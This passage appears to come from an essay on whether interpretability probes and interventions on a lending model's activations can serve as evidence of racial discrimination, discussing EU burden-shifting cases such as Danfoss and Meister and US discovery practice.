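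Interventions could also help identify the cause inside the model. Suppose an expert removed postcode information from the model's activations and the gap shrank from 18 points to 4, while removing random directions left it unchanged. The applicants could then argue that the model's use of postcodes caused most of the gap, and the bank would have to justify that use. The experiment might also show that a less discriminatory version of the model was available.

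### The burden of proof in EU law

EU equality law gives statistics a more formal role. Under the Race Equality Directive, which covers employment and services such as lending, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that it did not discriminate. According to the directive's preamble, national rules may allow claimants to establish indirect discrimination by statistical evidence. In a US disparate-treatment case, by contrast, the burden of persuading the court that discrimination occurred stays with the claimant throughout.

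The EU's Court of Justice has applied this approach to opaque decisions. In *Danfoss* (1989), men at a Danish company earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees could not tell how the company had set their pay. The court held that when a pay system is that opaque and women earn less on average across enough workers, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. By analogy, rejected applicants could argue that a bank should have to justify a significant gap in approval rates if nobody can explain its model.

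A company's silence can also count as evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a woman of Russian origin applied twice for a job in Germany and was rejected without an interview. The court held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to give her any information. A court might similarly consider a bank's refusal to let anyone test its model.

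These rules shift the burden based on outcomes and conduct, and a high probe score is neither an outcome nor conduct. Once the burden has shifted, the bank might cite its 51% probe accuracy in response, but one failed probe could not prove that race played no part in its decisions.

### Uses in litigation

The applicants would first use a probe to obtain more evidence. In a US civil case, each side can demand material relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. If the bank's model has public weights, the applicants' expert could run a probe before asking the bank for anything. A score of 96% on applications that include names would be a poor argument for disclosure, since a probe on almost any model would do well. But if the bank says it removes names, and a probe still predicts race accurately on realistic applications, the applicants have a good reason to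 ask what the model is responding to. They could then request saved versions of the model, logs and enough access to run interventions.

Later in the case, a probe could support stronger evidence. For instance, an expert might tell the jury that putting group A names on group B's applications added 28 approvals, and that swapping the race direction had a similar effect. The expert could use the probe's accuracy on new names to help explain why they call the direction a race direction. The bank could still argue that the direction also carries information about social class.

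Neither the 96% nor the 51% should be enough on its own to decide a discrimination case, because neither establishes how race affected the bank's decisions. A probe's result could decide a case only if the dispute were about the result itself, for example if a developer had promised not to release any model that its deception probe flagged too often and then released one.
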